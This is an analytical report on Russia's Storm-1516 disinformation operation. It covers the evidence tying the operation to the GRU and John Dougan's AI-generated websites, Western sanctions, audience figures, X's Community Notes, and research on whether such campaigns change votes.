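In *Treasury Sanctions Entities in Iran and Russia That Attempted to Interfere*, issued on 31 December 2024, the U.S. Department of the Treasury found that a GRU officer had directed Korovin and other CGE staff to carry out influence operations against the US election. It also said that the GRU had financed an AI server and at least 100 websites, and had helped pay the rent for the apartment that housed the server. CGE had manipulated a video to make baseless accusations against a vice-presidential candidate, whom the Treasury did not name.

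The Treasury did not mention Storm-1516, Dougan, Khoroshenky or Unit 29155 either. But it said the GRU unit oversaw "sabotage, political interference operations, and cyberwarfare targeting the West", almost exactly how the Post had described Unit 29155 two months earlier. The similar wording leaves little doubt that the Treasury meant Unit 29155. It also suggests that the Treasury and the Post may have relied on some of the same intelligence, so they should not count as fully independent sources.

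VIGINUM was more cautious in May 2025, calling Khoroshenky only a "potential officer" of the unit. The French service could not confirm that he, Unit 29155 or CGE was directly involved in Storm-1516, but it found its own evidence of links between them. The programme of a conference at a Moscow university in October 2022 listed Dougan, Korovin and a "Khoroshevsky", whom it described as CGE's deputy director. VIGINUM then searched leaked personal data and found a Khoroshenky with the same first name and patronymic who had given the address of the GRU's headquarters as his own. The same mistake had already helped journalists identify other GRU officers.

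These findings are the easiest to check because VIGINUM worked from public or leaked records. They make it likely that Khoroshenky belonged to the GRU and knew Dougan, but they do not show what he paid for.

Ukrainian intelligence makes the most direct accusation. According to Meduza, it says that Unit 29155, under Oleg Kushnir, paid for the servers and AI tools and that Khoroshenky coordinates Storm-1516. Meduza cites no documents for this, and Ukraine is at war with Russia, so the claims are most useful where they match other evidence. The claim about the payments matches it well, but there is little other evidence on whether Khoroshenky still coordinates the group.

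### Dougan's sites and server

Dougan had good reasons to cooperate with the GRU. He fled to Moscow in 2016. In 2017, Florida indicted him on 21 charges of extortion and wiretapping, and Russia granted him asylum but made him wait until 2023 for citizenship. According to the Post, Korovin and Khoroshenky presented themselves as supporters of his application while pointing out that he had few other options.

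By early 2024, Western companies had started to block some of Dougan's sites. He urged Korovin to pay for a server that would generate AI content without Western technology, and the server went into operation that summer. VIGINUM counted 84 new domains from his network on 10 May 2024 alone.

By March 2025, VIGINUM had connected at least 293 sites to the network. It started with sites that Dougan openly claimed and looked for others with similar registration and hosting. One fake French newspaper, for example, shared a server address with falconeye.tech, which promoted Dougan's business, and with at least ten other sites connected to him, which makes a coincidence unlikely.

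Researchers disagree about Dougan's role since then. In *Recent Social Design Agency leak points to Storm-1516 coordination*, gnidaproject found no clear evidence that he had helped run the websites from 2025 onwards, although his voice was recognisable in one later campaign. VIGINUM and Recorded Future attributed newer sites to the network he had built. Both findings could be right if CGE or the GRU kept his methods and gave the work to others. But the operators had become better at hiding, using a different page design for almost every site, so the lack of evidence doesn't prove that Dougan had stopped.

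The Treasury says the GRU paid a network of "U.S.-based facilitators". gnidaproject thinks this almost certainly means Dougan, but he had been living in Moscow for eight years, so the Treasury may have meant other people, whom it has not named.

### R-FBI and the remains of the troll factory

Meduza reports that R-FBI may write some of Storm-1516's material. VIGINUM found that people connected with R-FBI and a related group, the BRICS Journalists Association, usually shared Storm-1516's stories within hours, and it believes somebody asked them to.

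VIGINUM also found links to the surviving parts of Yevgeny Prigozhin's troll factory, which it calls Project Lakhta. At least 17 of the news outlets that Storm-1516 used to launder its stories had previously carried Lakhta's material. Former Lakhta staff may have brought these contacts with them. The overlap fits Microsoft's view that Storm-1516 is an offshoot of the troll factory, but doesn't show which individuals moved from one to the other.

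The same caution applies to paid influencers. The owner of the AlphaFox account knew that Simeon Boikov had paid him to post the fake Haitian voter video, but he may not have known who Boikov's client was. Using intermediaries protects the client, and some influencers may believe they are selling advertising.

### The Kremlin's part

Two European intelligence officials told Bloomberg that Sergei Kiriyenko, the first deputy head of Russia's Presidential Administration, directs the country's information war against the West. This could well include Storm-1516, but as Meduza reports their statement, the officials did not say that he approves its stories.

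Leaked files from the Social Design Agency, a Kremlin contractor that runs other influence operations, contain more specific evidence. In them, gnidaproject found messages from the account of Sofiya Zakharova, an official in the Presidential Administration. She shared a report on "successes in Armenia" with a contact code-named "Edward Bernays". The report described the campaign that falsely claimed Nikol Pashinyan owned a mansion in Marseille. Another report covered false corruption stories about Volodymyr Zelensky. gnidaproject had already attributed both campaigns to Storm-1516, and it is certain that Storm-1516's team wrote the reports.

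The reports mention 17 to 19 "counterparties" who spread the stories. That word suggests a business relationship, but it doesn't prove that every distributor was paid. The reports also focus on how many people the debunkings reached.

"Bernays" also sent instructions for a campaign to embarrass Norway as host of the 2025 Internet Governance Forum. That makes it even more likely that the false story about poisoned river water targeted the forum, not Norway's election. In another message, "Bernays" linked to an article about the arrests in Germany over cars with blocked exhaust pipes and wrote, "they're writing about us."

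gnidaproject thinks that "Bernays" very probably has ties to the GRU, because the messages concern sabotage of a kind that other sources attribute to it. If so, they show military intelligence and the Presidential Administration working together on Storm-1516. But nobody has publicly identified "Bernays", and gnidaproject itself says the GRU's exact role is unclear. Even the name Unit 29155 may be out of date, since a newer GRU department has reportedly absorbed it.

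Zakharova's messages are better evidence of Kremlin involvement than the officials' general statement about Kiriyenko, because they show that an official in his administration received reports on the stories. None of the messages that gnidaproject describes shows Kiriyenko ordering a story.

### What the accused say

When the Post called, Dougan denied running DC Weekly, knowing Korovin or Khoroshenky, or having any connection to the Russian government. "No one sends me money for anything," he said. He later said that he worked as an IT consultant for an American company and that the documents must be fabricated. He added that if the sites were his, he would be "merely fighting fire with fire", because the West was lying about everything.

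His claim not to know Korovin is very hard to believe. VIGINUM found that the two had attended many of the same events since at least 2021, and published a photograph of them together at one. The shared server addresses also contradict his denial about the sites, but his denial about GRU money has to be judged on the payment records.

Korovin called the allegations a random collection of information, most of it "absurd and ridiculous", and described himself as an academic. Dugin said that suggestions of ties to the GRU were completely unjustified. Khoroshenky did not respond. The Russian state has denied interference in general terms, including through its embassy in Berlin after Germany's diplomatic protest in December 2025. None of these replies explains the recorded payments.

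### How a single story gets its label

Evidence that the GRU paid for servers does not show who made a particular video, so researchers attribute a story by comparing its plot, website, performers and the accounts that first shared it with earlier cases. No single clue is present in every case. Of the 77 operations VIGINUM studied, 45 began on throwaway accounts and at least 18 on Dougan's network. VIGINUM could confirm laundering by a foreign news outlet in only about half of the 77.

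Some similarities between the operations are very hard to explain as coincidence. Three false stories from September 2023 first appeared on different YouTube accounts, all created on 30 September 2022. The operators had probably bought the accounts from the same supplier. VIGINUM also recognised one French-speaking man in three separate operations. An imitator would have trouble hiring the same performer, even if they could copy a story about a whistleblower.

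The accounts that share a story are a weaker clue because they may also work for others, as researchers found with REST Media in Moldova. The British government also links REST Media to Rybar in OFSI's *Financial Sanctions Notice* (2025), which lists the site's address among Rybar's websites.

A story on Dougan's network did not necessarily come from Storm-1516. According to VIGINUM, R-FBI and outlets linked to Russian intelligence also publish there.

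Researchers could reasonably attribute some stories to either Storm-1516 or Lakhta. In October 2023 a video presented the false testimony of an Algerian who said he had joined Ukraine's Azov battalion. VIGINUM counts the video as a Storm-1516 operation, but concluded that its purpose was to publicise a fake Azov recruitment site that Lakhta had registered ten days earlier. VIGINUM found a similar case that December and concluded that the two groups must have coordinated.

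The leaked reports to Zakharova provide a rare check on these methods. gnidaproject had used public clues to attribute the Marseille and Zelensky campaigns to the same operation, and the reports on both later turned up together in a Kremlin official's messages. Two campaigns are too few to estimate an error rate, especially as both were typical of Storm-1516. These methods are probably least reliable for simple fakes that anyone could make, such as the dubbed newscast about Troy Jackson in Maine. A few wrong attributions would change the totals but hardly weaken the case that Russia runs the operation.

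### The sanctions

The United States, the EU and the United Kingdom have sanctioned CGE, but on different grounds. The table lists the main measures against people and organisations connected with Storm-1516.

| Date | Authority | Target | Legal ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 December 2024 | EU | GRU Unit 29155 | Destabilising activities abroad; the unit is known for assassinations |
| 31 December 2024 | United States | CGE and Korovin | Interference in the 2024 election (Executive Order 13848); CGE also for acting for the GRU, and Korovin for leading CGE |
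| 15 July 2025 | EU | CGE, R-FBI, BRICS Journalists Association and Boikov | Russia's destabilising activities, including information manipulation (Decision 2024/2643) |
| 9 December 2025 | United Kingdom | CGE and Dugin | Destabilising Ukraine (Russia Regulations 2019) |
| 15 December 2025 | EU | Dougan | Information manipulation and interference (Decision 2024/2643) |

Agence Europe's *Hybrid threats* reports that the EU listed Unit 29155 for its role in foreign assassinations and destabilisation. This first measure was not about Storm-1516. A year later, on the same day it sanctioned Dougan, the EU sanctioned three of the unit's officers for cyberattacks.

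The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2025/1443* (2025) names Storm-1516. It sanctions Boikov partly for paying AlphaFox's owner, and the BRICS Journalists Association for spreading the operation's stories. *Russian hybrid threats*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), says that CGE orchestrated campaigns to influence elections in Western countries. For R-FBI and the journalists' association, it instead gives the example of a false story that French soldiers had kidnapped children from Niger. In March 2026 the EU added Adrien Bocquet to the sanctions list. He is a former French soldier living in Russia whose X account had released at least one of the operation's videos.

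Britain's legal ground for sanctions did not require any finding about elections. The UK government nevertheless says in *UK action against Russian foreign information warfare* that CGE "coordinated support" for Storm-1516. In May 2026 it sanctioned 56 more people and organisations, targeting the Social Design Agency and other groups.

These decisions add less evidence than their number suggests. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2025/2572* (2025) says Dougan is "publicly accused" of running the CopyCop sites and cites reports by Western authorities and investigators. The British paper says it also relies partly on open sources. Treating the Post, the Treasury, the EU and Britain as four separate confirmations would probably mean counting some of the same information more than once.

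The four measures from 31 December 2024 to 15 December 2025 do not list Khoroshenky, the man most often accused of coordinating the operation. The authorities may have lacked evidence they could publish, or may have preferred to sanction the organisation he worked through.

### Output before and after

The sanctions have not visibly reduced Storm-1516's output. VIGINUM's list contains 65 operations from August 2023 to the end of 2024, or about four a month. It contains 12 from the nine weeks after the American sanctions, or nearly six a month. Germany's election campaign could explain the increase.

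Comparing the first quarters of 2025 and 2026 is fairer, since the operators were working on an election in both, and Meduza reports that output doubled between them. By January 2026 CGE was under American, EU and British sanctions, and the EU had also sanctioned R-FBI and Dougan. The operation continued after that, with false stories about the Baltic states that DFRLab documented in September 2026 and the fakes against American candidates in October.

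Output might have grown even faster without the sanctions, and researchers may have become better at finding the stories. But if the sanctions had seriously disrupted the operation, a doubling of output would be very surprising.

The sanctions were always likely to have a limited effect on people in Moscow. They freeze assets that the targets hold in Western countries and ban most dealings with them. American law also forbids US citizens to accept money from CGE, which could in principle deter influencers. The ban is a much weaker deterrent if an intermediary pays and the influencer never learns that CGE is the client.

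Sanctions seem to work better against organisations that need a stable public identity. Odessa Journal's *Storm-1516*, summarising NewsGuard's data, reports that Russia's sanctioned official outlets became less active in 2025. Two other pro-Kremlin news sites, Euromore and Golos, stopped operating normally after Britain sanctioned them in December 2025. By May 2026 Britain was sanctioning two new sites, which it said were continuing their predecessors' work.

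Storm-1516 can replace a site even more easily. Since 2025, according to gnidaproject, its operators have usually made a new throwaway site for each story, except in larger campaigns such as those in Germany and Moldova. That change and Dougan's apparent withdrawal from the websites came soon after the American sanctions, but also soon after the Post exposed his links to the GRU, which would have been reason enough to rely on him less.

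Western hosting companies had a clearer effect by refusing service. Their refusals led the GRU to pay for Dougan's server, which made the operation more expensive but also gave him equipment that those companies could not switch off.

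## Reach, platform action and the effect on votes

Sanctions did not visibly slow Storm-1516, but more output does not necessarily mean a larger effect on voters. The table lists the operation's main election campaigns by date, with the highest published audience figures for each.

| Election | Leading fabrications | Highest published audience | Official response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, parliament, June–July 2024 | Fake coalition website offering a "Macron bonus" | None published | Government condemned it ten months later | Left-wing alliance won the most seats |
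| United States, president, November 2024 | Hit-and-run claim against Harris, abuse claims against Walz, staged ballot fraud | More than 7 million views on X for the hit-and-run story | Agencies blamed Russia, in one case within a day | Trump won |
| Germany, parliament, February 2025 | Abuse claims against Habeck and Merz, ballots without the AfD | At least 25 million views for 12 stories | Interior ministry warned two days before the vote; formal accusation in December | CDU/CSU won, AfD came second |
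| Moldova, parliament, September 2025 | Scandals about Sandu, ballots already marked for PAS | 2.4 million views for one post, 17.7 million on X for all stories | Police acted mainly against local networks | PAS kept its majority |
| France, municipal, March 2026 | Copy of a Paris candidate's website | None published; officials called its visibility low | VIGINUM exposed it before the first round | Grégoire won Paris |
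| Hungary, parliament, April 2026 | Embezzlement and conscription claims, invented memoir about Magyar | About 100,000 people reached by Facebook ads | Government dismissed reports of Russian agents | Magyar's party beat Orbán's |
| Armenia, parliament, June 2026 | Claims that Pashinyan was giving away land and water | 24 million views on X for one story, 149.5 million for 15 campaigns | Government denied several stories | Pashinyan won |
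| United States, Congress, November 2026 | Abuse claims against Talarico and Brown | More than 1.3 million views for one post about Talarico | No known federal attribution of the videos | Both Democrats won |

These audience figures can't be ranked. Some cover a single post and others a dozen stories, the German figure includes stories from R-FBI, and the Hungarian one counts people instead of views.

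### A small stock of plots

Most of the campaigns relied on invented stories of corruption, sexual abuse or election fraud. Darren Linvill of Clemson told NPR that the operators use anything that will make a candidate "seem degenerate, seem corrupt, seem incapable." A French official told Huet and colleagues that the operators choose sex and crime because such stories usually draw more views. The Armenian figures only partly support this. The false story about Anna Hakobyan's affair drew the most likes, reposts and other interactions, but it got less than a third as many views as the false story about territory.

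The operators also reuse plots, such as the fake former pupil in the stories about Tim Walz and James Talarico and the staged destruction of ballots in Pennsylvania and Hamburg. They tend to release election-fraud stories late, which leaves officials little time to respond. In the United States in 2024 and in Germany, these stories came out in the last two weeks before the vote, and in Moldova one came out the day before. Personal scandals can appear much earlier, as the false claims about Édouard Philippe's health did, almost nine months before France's presidential election.

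Decisions about Ukraine also influence when the false stories appear. Huet and colleagues found that false stories about France closely followed French gestures of support for Ukraine, such as Emmanuel Macron's meetings with Volodymyr Zelensky. The hoax about Friedrich Merz's plane came out two days before Germany's parliament passed a budget with an extra €3 billion for Ukraine.

NewsGuard counted 11 false claims against the United States in 2024 and only one in 2025. Huet and colleagues link this drop to American aid to Ukraine, which fell by 99 percent in 2025 according to the Kiel Institute, a German research centre. But 2024 was also an election year, so the effect of the aid cut is hard to separate from that of the election. The operators returned for the 2026 midterms, which suggests that an election can make a country a target again even after it has cut its aid.

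The campaigns differed most in whom they tried to reach. In Hungary, the operators mostly kept material for voters separate from English-language material for readers abroad. In Armenia, they partly mixed the two, and gnidaproject found posts on X that linked to Armenian-language sites. The published audience figures for Moldova and Armenia come mainly from English-language posts, so they are a poor measure of how many voters saw the stories.

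The number of operations also varied widely, from one known operation in the French snap election to 45 in Armenia over about a year. Until mid-2025 the operators mostly used websites of invented local newspapers, but since July 2025 they have repeatedly copied the names and logos of real ones. Huet and colleagues found nine French journalists whose bylines the operators had stolen. Copying a real newspaper makes a site more convincing at first glance, but it also gives that newspaper a reason to investigate and complain.

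Government agencies exposed many of the fakes in the United States in 2024 and in France, but journalists, researchers and volunteers did most of that work in Hungary and during the 2026 midterms.

### What a view count measures

X counts a view when a logged-in user sees a post, whether in their feed, in search results or on a profile. X's *About view counts* explains that one person can add several views, for example by seeing a post on a computer and then on a phone. Authors also add to the count when they look at their own posts. A view counts even if the user doesn't play the attached video, so a post with a million views may have had far fewer people watch the supposed witness.

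X's view count can also be too low, because it excludes views of posts embedded in other websites and views of screenshots shared in messaging apps.

NewsGuard, which has published the largest totals, found 34 false claims from Storm-1516 against France and Germany between January 2025 and late February 2026. The claims appeared in 175,000 posts and articles and had 274 million views on X. Twelve of them came in the first half of 2025 and had 97 million views, and 18 came in the second half and had 147 million views.

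Both numbers rose by about half, so the average claim had roughly eight million views in each period. The operation reached more people, or the same people more often, because it released more stories. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s biggest disinformation machine isn’t RT* (2025) gives a similar average for November 2025, when five claims had 43 million views.

These averages are lower than the "tens of millions of views" that NewsGuard's *The Who and How of Ten Years of Russian Disinformation* describes as common for the operation's stories. Some stories do reach that level, such as the false one linking Macron to Jeffrey Epstein, which had 20.4 million views across 38,000 posts, or about 540 per post. The story about Merz's plane had fewer views but about 5,500 per post, so it seems to have relied more on a few large accounts. The French foreign ministry rebutted the Epstein story on X, and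 the totals don't show how many other posts disputed it.

Most of the French total has no direct connection to an election. France held no national vote in 2025, and 10 of the 21 claims about the country attacked Macron or his wife, neither of whom was running for office. The German total includes false stories about rigged ballots, but NewsGuard did not publish separate view counts for them.

NewsGuard's count of 24 Storm-1516 claims in 2025 covers only falsehoods about the war between Russia and Ukraine (Maitland and Lee, 2025, *400 and Counting*). Adding together the later figures for France, Germany, Ukraine and the United States gives a total of at least 56 claims for the year.

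Bloomberg mainly counted stories and the accounts that spread them. The X account Johnny Midnight, which has 630,000 followers according to Meduza, shared almost 60 fabrications. If every follower saw each one once, the total would be nearly 38 million views from the same 630,000 people. X's view totals are therefore a poor measure of how many people are reached when the same accounts share one story after another.

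View counts also include people who cannot vote in the targeted country. In June 2026 Andrew Bridgen, a former British member of parliament, posted a fake video about Merz that the Gnida Project thinks was probably the work of Storm-1516. NewsGuard recorded 1.1 million views, 3,400 likes and 830 reposts within a day. Bridgen's post was in English, so probably few of those viewers were German voters.

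A better estimate of the number of voters reached would correct for automated accounts, foreign viewers and repeated views:

N = V × (1 − b) × d / r

Here V is the number of views, b is the share from automated accounts, d is the share of the remaining views from eligible voters in the country concerned, and r is the average number of times each of those voters saw the material.

The 15 Armenian campaigns drew 149.5 million views. If half of those were automated, 2 percent of the rest came from Armenian voters and each of those voters saw five posts, the campaigns would have reached about 300,000 voters. If Armenian voters accounted for only half a percent of the genuine views, the number would fall to about 75,000. Only the view count was measured. X is best placed to estimate the other figures, but it has not published the data needed to do so.

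### Corrections that rarely appeared

X relies heavily on Community Notes, a system in which users write and rate corrections that appear under posts. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, a note becomes public only if users who have disagreed about earlier notes agree that it is helpful. This makes it harder for one political side to use notes against the other, but it also makes a note less likely to appear when the two sides disagree about whether a politician did something scandalous, even if the scandal is invented.

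Fewer than 20 percent of the nearly 200 fakes that Bloomberg identified carried a note, according to Big Take. It is unclear whether that figure includes fakes with a note on only one of their many copies. If it does, an even smaller share of the posts had one.

More than nine in ten Community Notes on X, across all subjects, are never published, according to a study reported by Chopra (2025). The Columbia Journalism Review later found that well over three-quarters of the notes written since September had not received a final rating.

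X has allowed automated note-writing since July 2025. Indicator found that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3 percent of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. AI can draft a correction within minutes, which could help against a video that gains most of its views in a day. But other users still have to rate the note before anyone else sees it, and CJR found the same backlog for notes written by people and by AI.

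Visible notes seem to reduce the spread of posts. A study in Nature Communications, summarised in EconoTimes' *X Accounted for 55% of Tracked Midterm False-Claim Appearances, NewsGuard Says* (2026), tracked 237,180 posts with notes or proposed notes, and their reposts, between October 2022 and June 2024. Displaying a note cut a post's later spread by 61.2 percent on average. The estimated reduction in total engagement across the system was only 14.9 percent, presumably because many notes appeared late or not at all. Notes also had less effect on political posts and on posts by prominent accounts, both of which are important for Storm-1516.

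There was no sign of improvement during the midterms. NewsGuard found that 93.1 percent of the false midterm claims it examined on X had no note, according to an AFP report that EconoTimes cites. AFP said 13 posts did have one, which would mean NewsGuard examined about 188 posts if those 13 were the remaining 6.9 percent. The figure covers false claims from every source, including Americans, so it can't show how X treated Storm-1516's videos.

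### Suspensions and the EU's fine

X also suspended some accounts, though it soon restored the Johnny Midnight account. About 20 other accounts that often spread the stories disappeared while Bloomberg was investigating, according to Bloomberg's Big Take. X declined to comment.

The restored account is especially useful to the operators because its owner pays X for a blue checkmark, which has made its posts more visible since February 2024. gnidaproject has linked Johnny Midnight to material from a content network that OpenAI exposed and associated with Rybar. X may have had a good reason to reverse the ban, but it has not explained the decision, so outsiders cannot judge it.

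Big Take mentions Storm-1516 and the EU's €120 million fine on X together, which could give the impression that the EU fined X for carrying these fakes. The fine was for breaches of transparency rules in the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Bellissens (2026), in *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*, lists the three grounds:

- The blue checkmark misled users, because anyone could buy it without X verifying who they were.
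- X's public archive of advertisements was incomplete and hard to use, and some of its information was wrong.
- X obstructed researchers who wanted access to its data.

The Commission fined X on 5 December 2025 without having to decide whether any post was false. The fine was the first penalty under the law, according to *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026). A separate part of the EU's investigation was still open when Bloomberg's podcast appeared in May 2026.

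On 15 July 2026 the EU accepted changes that X had proposed in response to the infringements, according to Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026). X nevertheless asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision, and in September the US Justice Department applied to support X's case. The Commission said it would defend the fine.

Two of the grounds, checkmarks and data access, are still relevant to Storm-1516. Johnny Midnight had the kind of checkmark the Commission considered misleading. Better access to data could help researchers detect automated accounts and repeated sharing, though they would probably need more than public data to find out where viewers live. An order to remove Storm-1516's stories would need a different legal basis.

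### Reinforcing beliefs and changing results

Chris Kremidas-Courtney of the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, wrote in *A wake-up call for Europe's cognitive defence* (2025) that disinformation is now "convincing enough to swing elections," but the article does not measure any effect on votes. He also argues that Storm-1516 aims to confuse people more than to convince them. That confusion may not favour any candidate.

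Linvill is much more doubtful and thinks the stories mainly reinforce what people already believe. Reinforcement can still affect an election if it changes who votes, for example by making angry supporters more likely to vote or disappointed ones more likely to stay at home. Lisa Kaplan of Alethea thinks late posts are aimed mainly at turnout. She told NPR that Russia resembles a "dark money PAC", an American campaign group that hides its donors, and that the important question is whether its messages influence people.

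In a close race, an influence campaign would need to sway few people to change the result. Moldova's 2024 referendum on EU membership passed by roughly 10,000 votes out of nearly 1.5 million, so it would have failed if about 5,000 supporters had voted no instead. About 10,000 would have had to stay home, because an abstention removes a yes vote without adding a no vote. But persuading a loyal supporter to stay home may be easier than converting one.

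This argument shows that a small effect could matter, but not that the fakes had one. The election results can't settle the question either. The AfD doubled its vote share, but most of that gain came before Storm-1516's German campaign, and Orbán might have lost by a wider margin without the fakes.

Even if Russian interference were proven to have affected a vote, Storm-1516 would not necessarily be responsible, because other Russian operations were usually active at the same time. The EU's diplomatic service counted 540 incidents of foreign information manipulation in 2025 and attributed 29 percent of them to Russia (EEAS, 2026). It also found Russian interference in elections in Poland, the Czech Republic and Côte d'Ivoire, where Storm-1516 has no known campaign.

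### What research on older campaigns found

The best direct evidence on Russian campaigns is now historical. It concerns the Internet Research Agency's work on Twitter before the platform became X.

Gregory Eady and colleagues (2023) studied the 2016 US presidential election by surveying almost 1,500 Americans more than once and linking their answers to the posts in their Twitter feeds. One percent of the users accounted for 70 percent of the exposure to accounts run by Russia's Internet Research Agency, and most of the exposure was among strong Republicans. Posts from American politicians and news media were far more common than the agency's. The researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure to the agency's accounts and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting.

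Christopher Bail and colleagues (2020) found a similar result when they studied 1,239 American Twitter users over about a month in late 2017. Those who interacted with the agency's accounts did not change substantially on any of six measures of political attitudes and behaviour. They were already unusually interested in politics and mostly followed people who agreed with them.

Neither study was an experiment, so people who followed or answered the troll accounts may have differed from others in ways the researchers could not observe. The samples were also too small to rule out a shift of a percentage point or less.

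Experiments on ordinary American campaigning support the same conclusion. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2018) combined 49 field experiments in which campaigns contacted randomly chosen voters, for example by post or on the doorstep. Their best estimate of the average effect on whom people voted for in a general election was zero. If professional campaigns with local volunteers rarely change votes, a stranger's video on X is unlikely to change many.

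Older findings about the troll factory and ordinary campaigns are a good reason to expect small effects from Storm-1516's campaigns, but they can't establish that there were none. Storm-1516 differs from both because it invents serious accusations against named people, which may have more effect than slogans, particularly when voters know little about a candidate. It can also produce convincing video at a scale that was impossible in 2016. In one survey, reading DC Weekly's articles raised agreement with their main claims, but the survey did not measure votes.

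### How to measure an effect

In a better study of Storm-1516, researchers would recruit a panel of eligible voters before the campaign, record with their consent which fakes appeared in their feeds, and interview them before and after the election. They would then compare changes among people who saw the fakes with changes among similar people who did not. The panel would have to include people who didn't vote, or the study would miss any effect on turnout.

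Such a panel would have to be very large. For a simple comparison of two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is approximately

n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p) / δ²

Here p is the share of people who support the candidate, and δ is the smallest effect the study should be able to detect. The values 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm and 80 percent chance of finding a real effect. If p is one half, each group needs about 9,800 people to detect an effect of two percentage points and about 39,200 to detect an effect of one point.

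Finding enough people who saw the fakes is difficult. If only one panel member in 20 had seen them, the panel would need about 100,000 members to detect a two-point effect, even with a very large comparison group. Asking members how they voted previously would make the estimates more precise and reduce this number somewhat.

An experiment by X would give much clearer evidence. Once researchers had identified a fake, X could hide it from a random half of its users and record each time they would otherwise have seen it. Researchers could then compare users who saw the fake with those who would have seen it if X hadn't hidden it, so differences in political interest or online habits would no longer distort the result. In the United States, public records could show which participants voted, but only a survey could show whom they voted for.

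One objection is that X would knowingly leave a false accusation visible to the other half of users. It could instead promptly attach a correction for a random half and remove the fake for everyone else. That would be more ethical, but it would measure the effect of a correction compared with removal, not the full effect of an uncorrected fake. Users might also hear about the story from friends or the news, which would reduce any measured difference between the groups.

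A survey of voters in Moldova and Armenia would cover only part of the intended audience. Researchers would also need to ask American and European readers of the English-language posts whether they had become less willing to support those countries.
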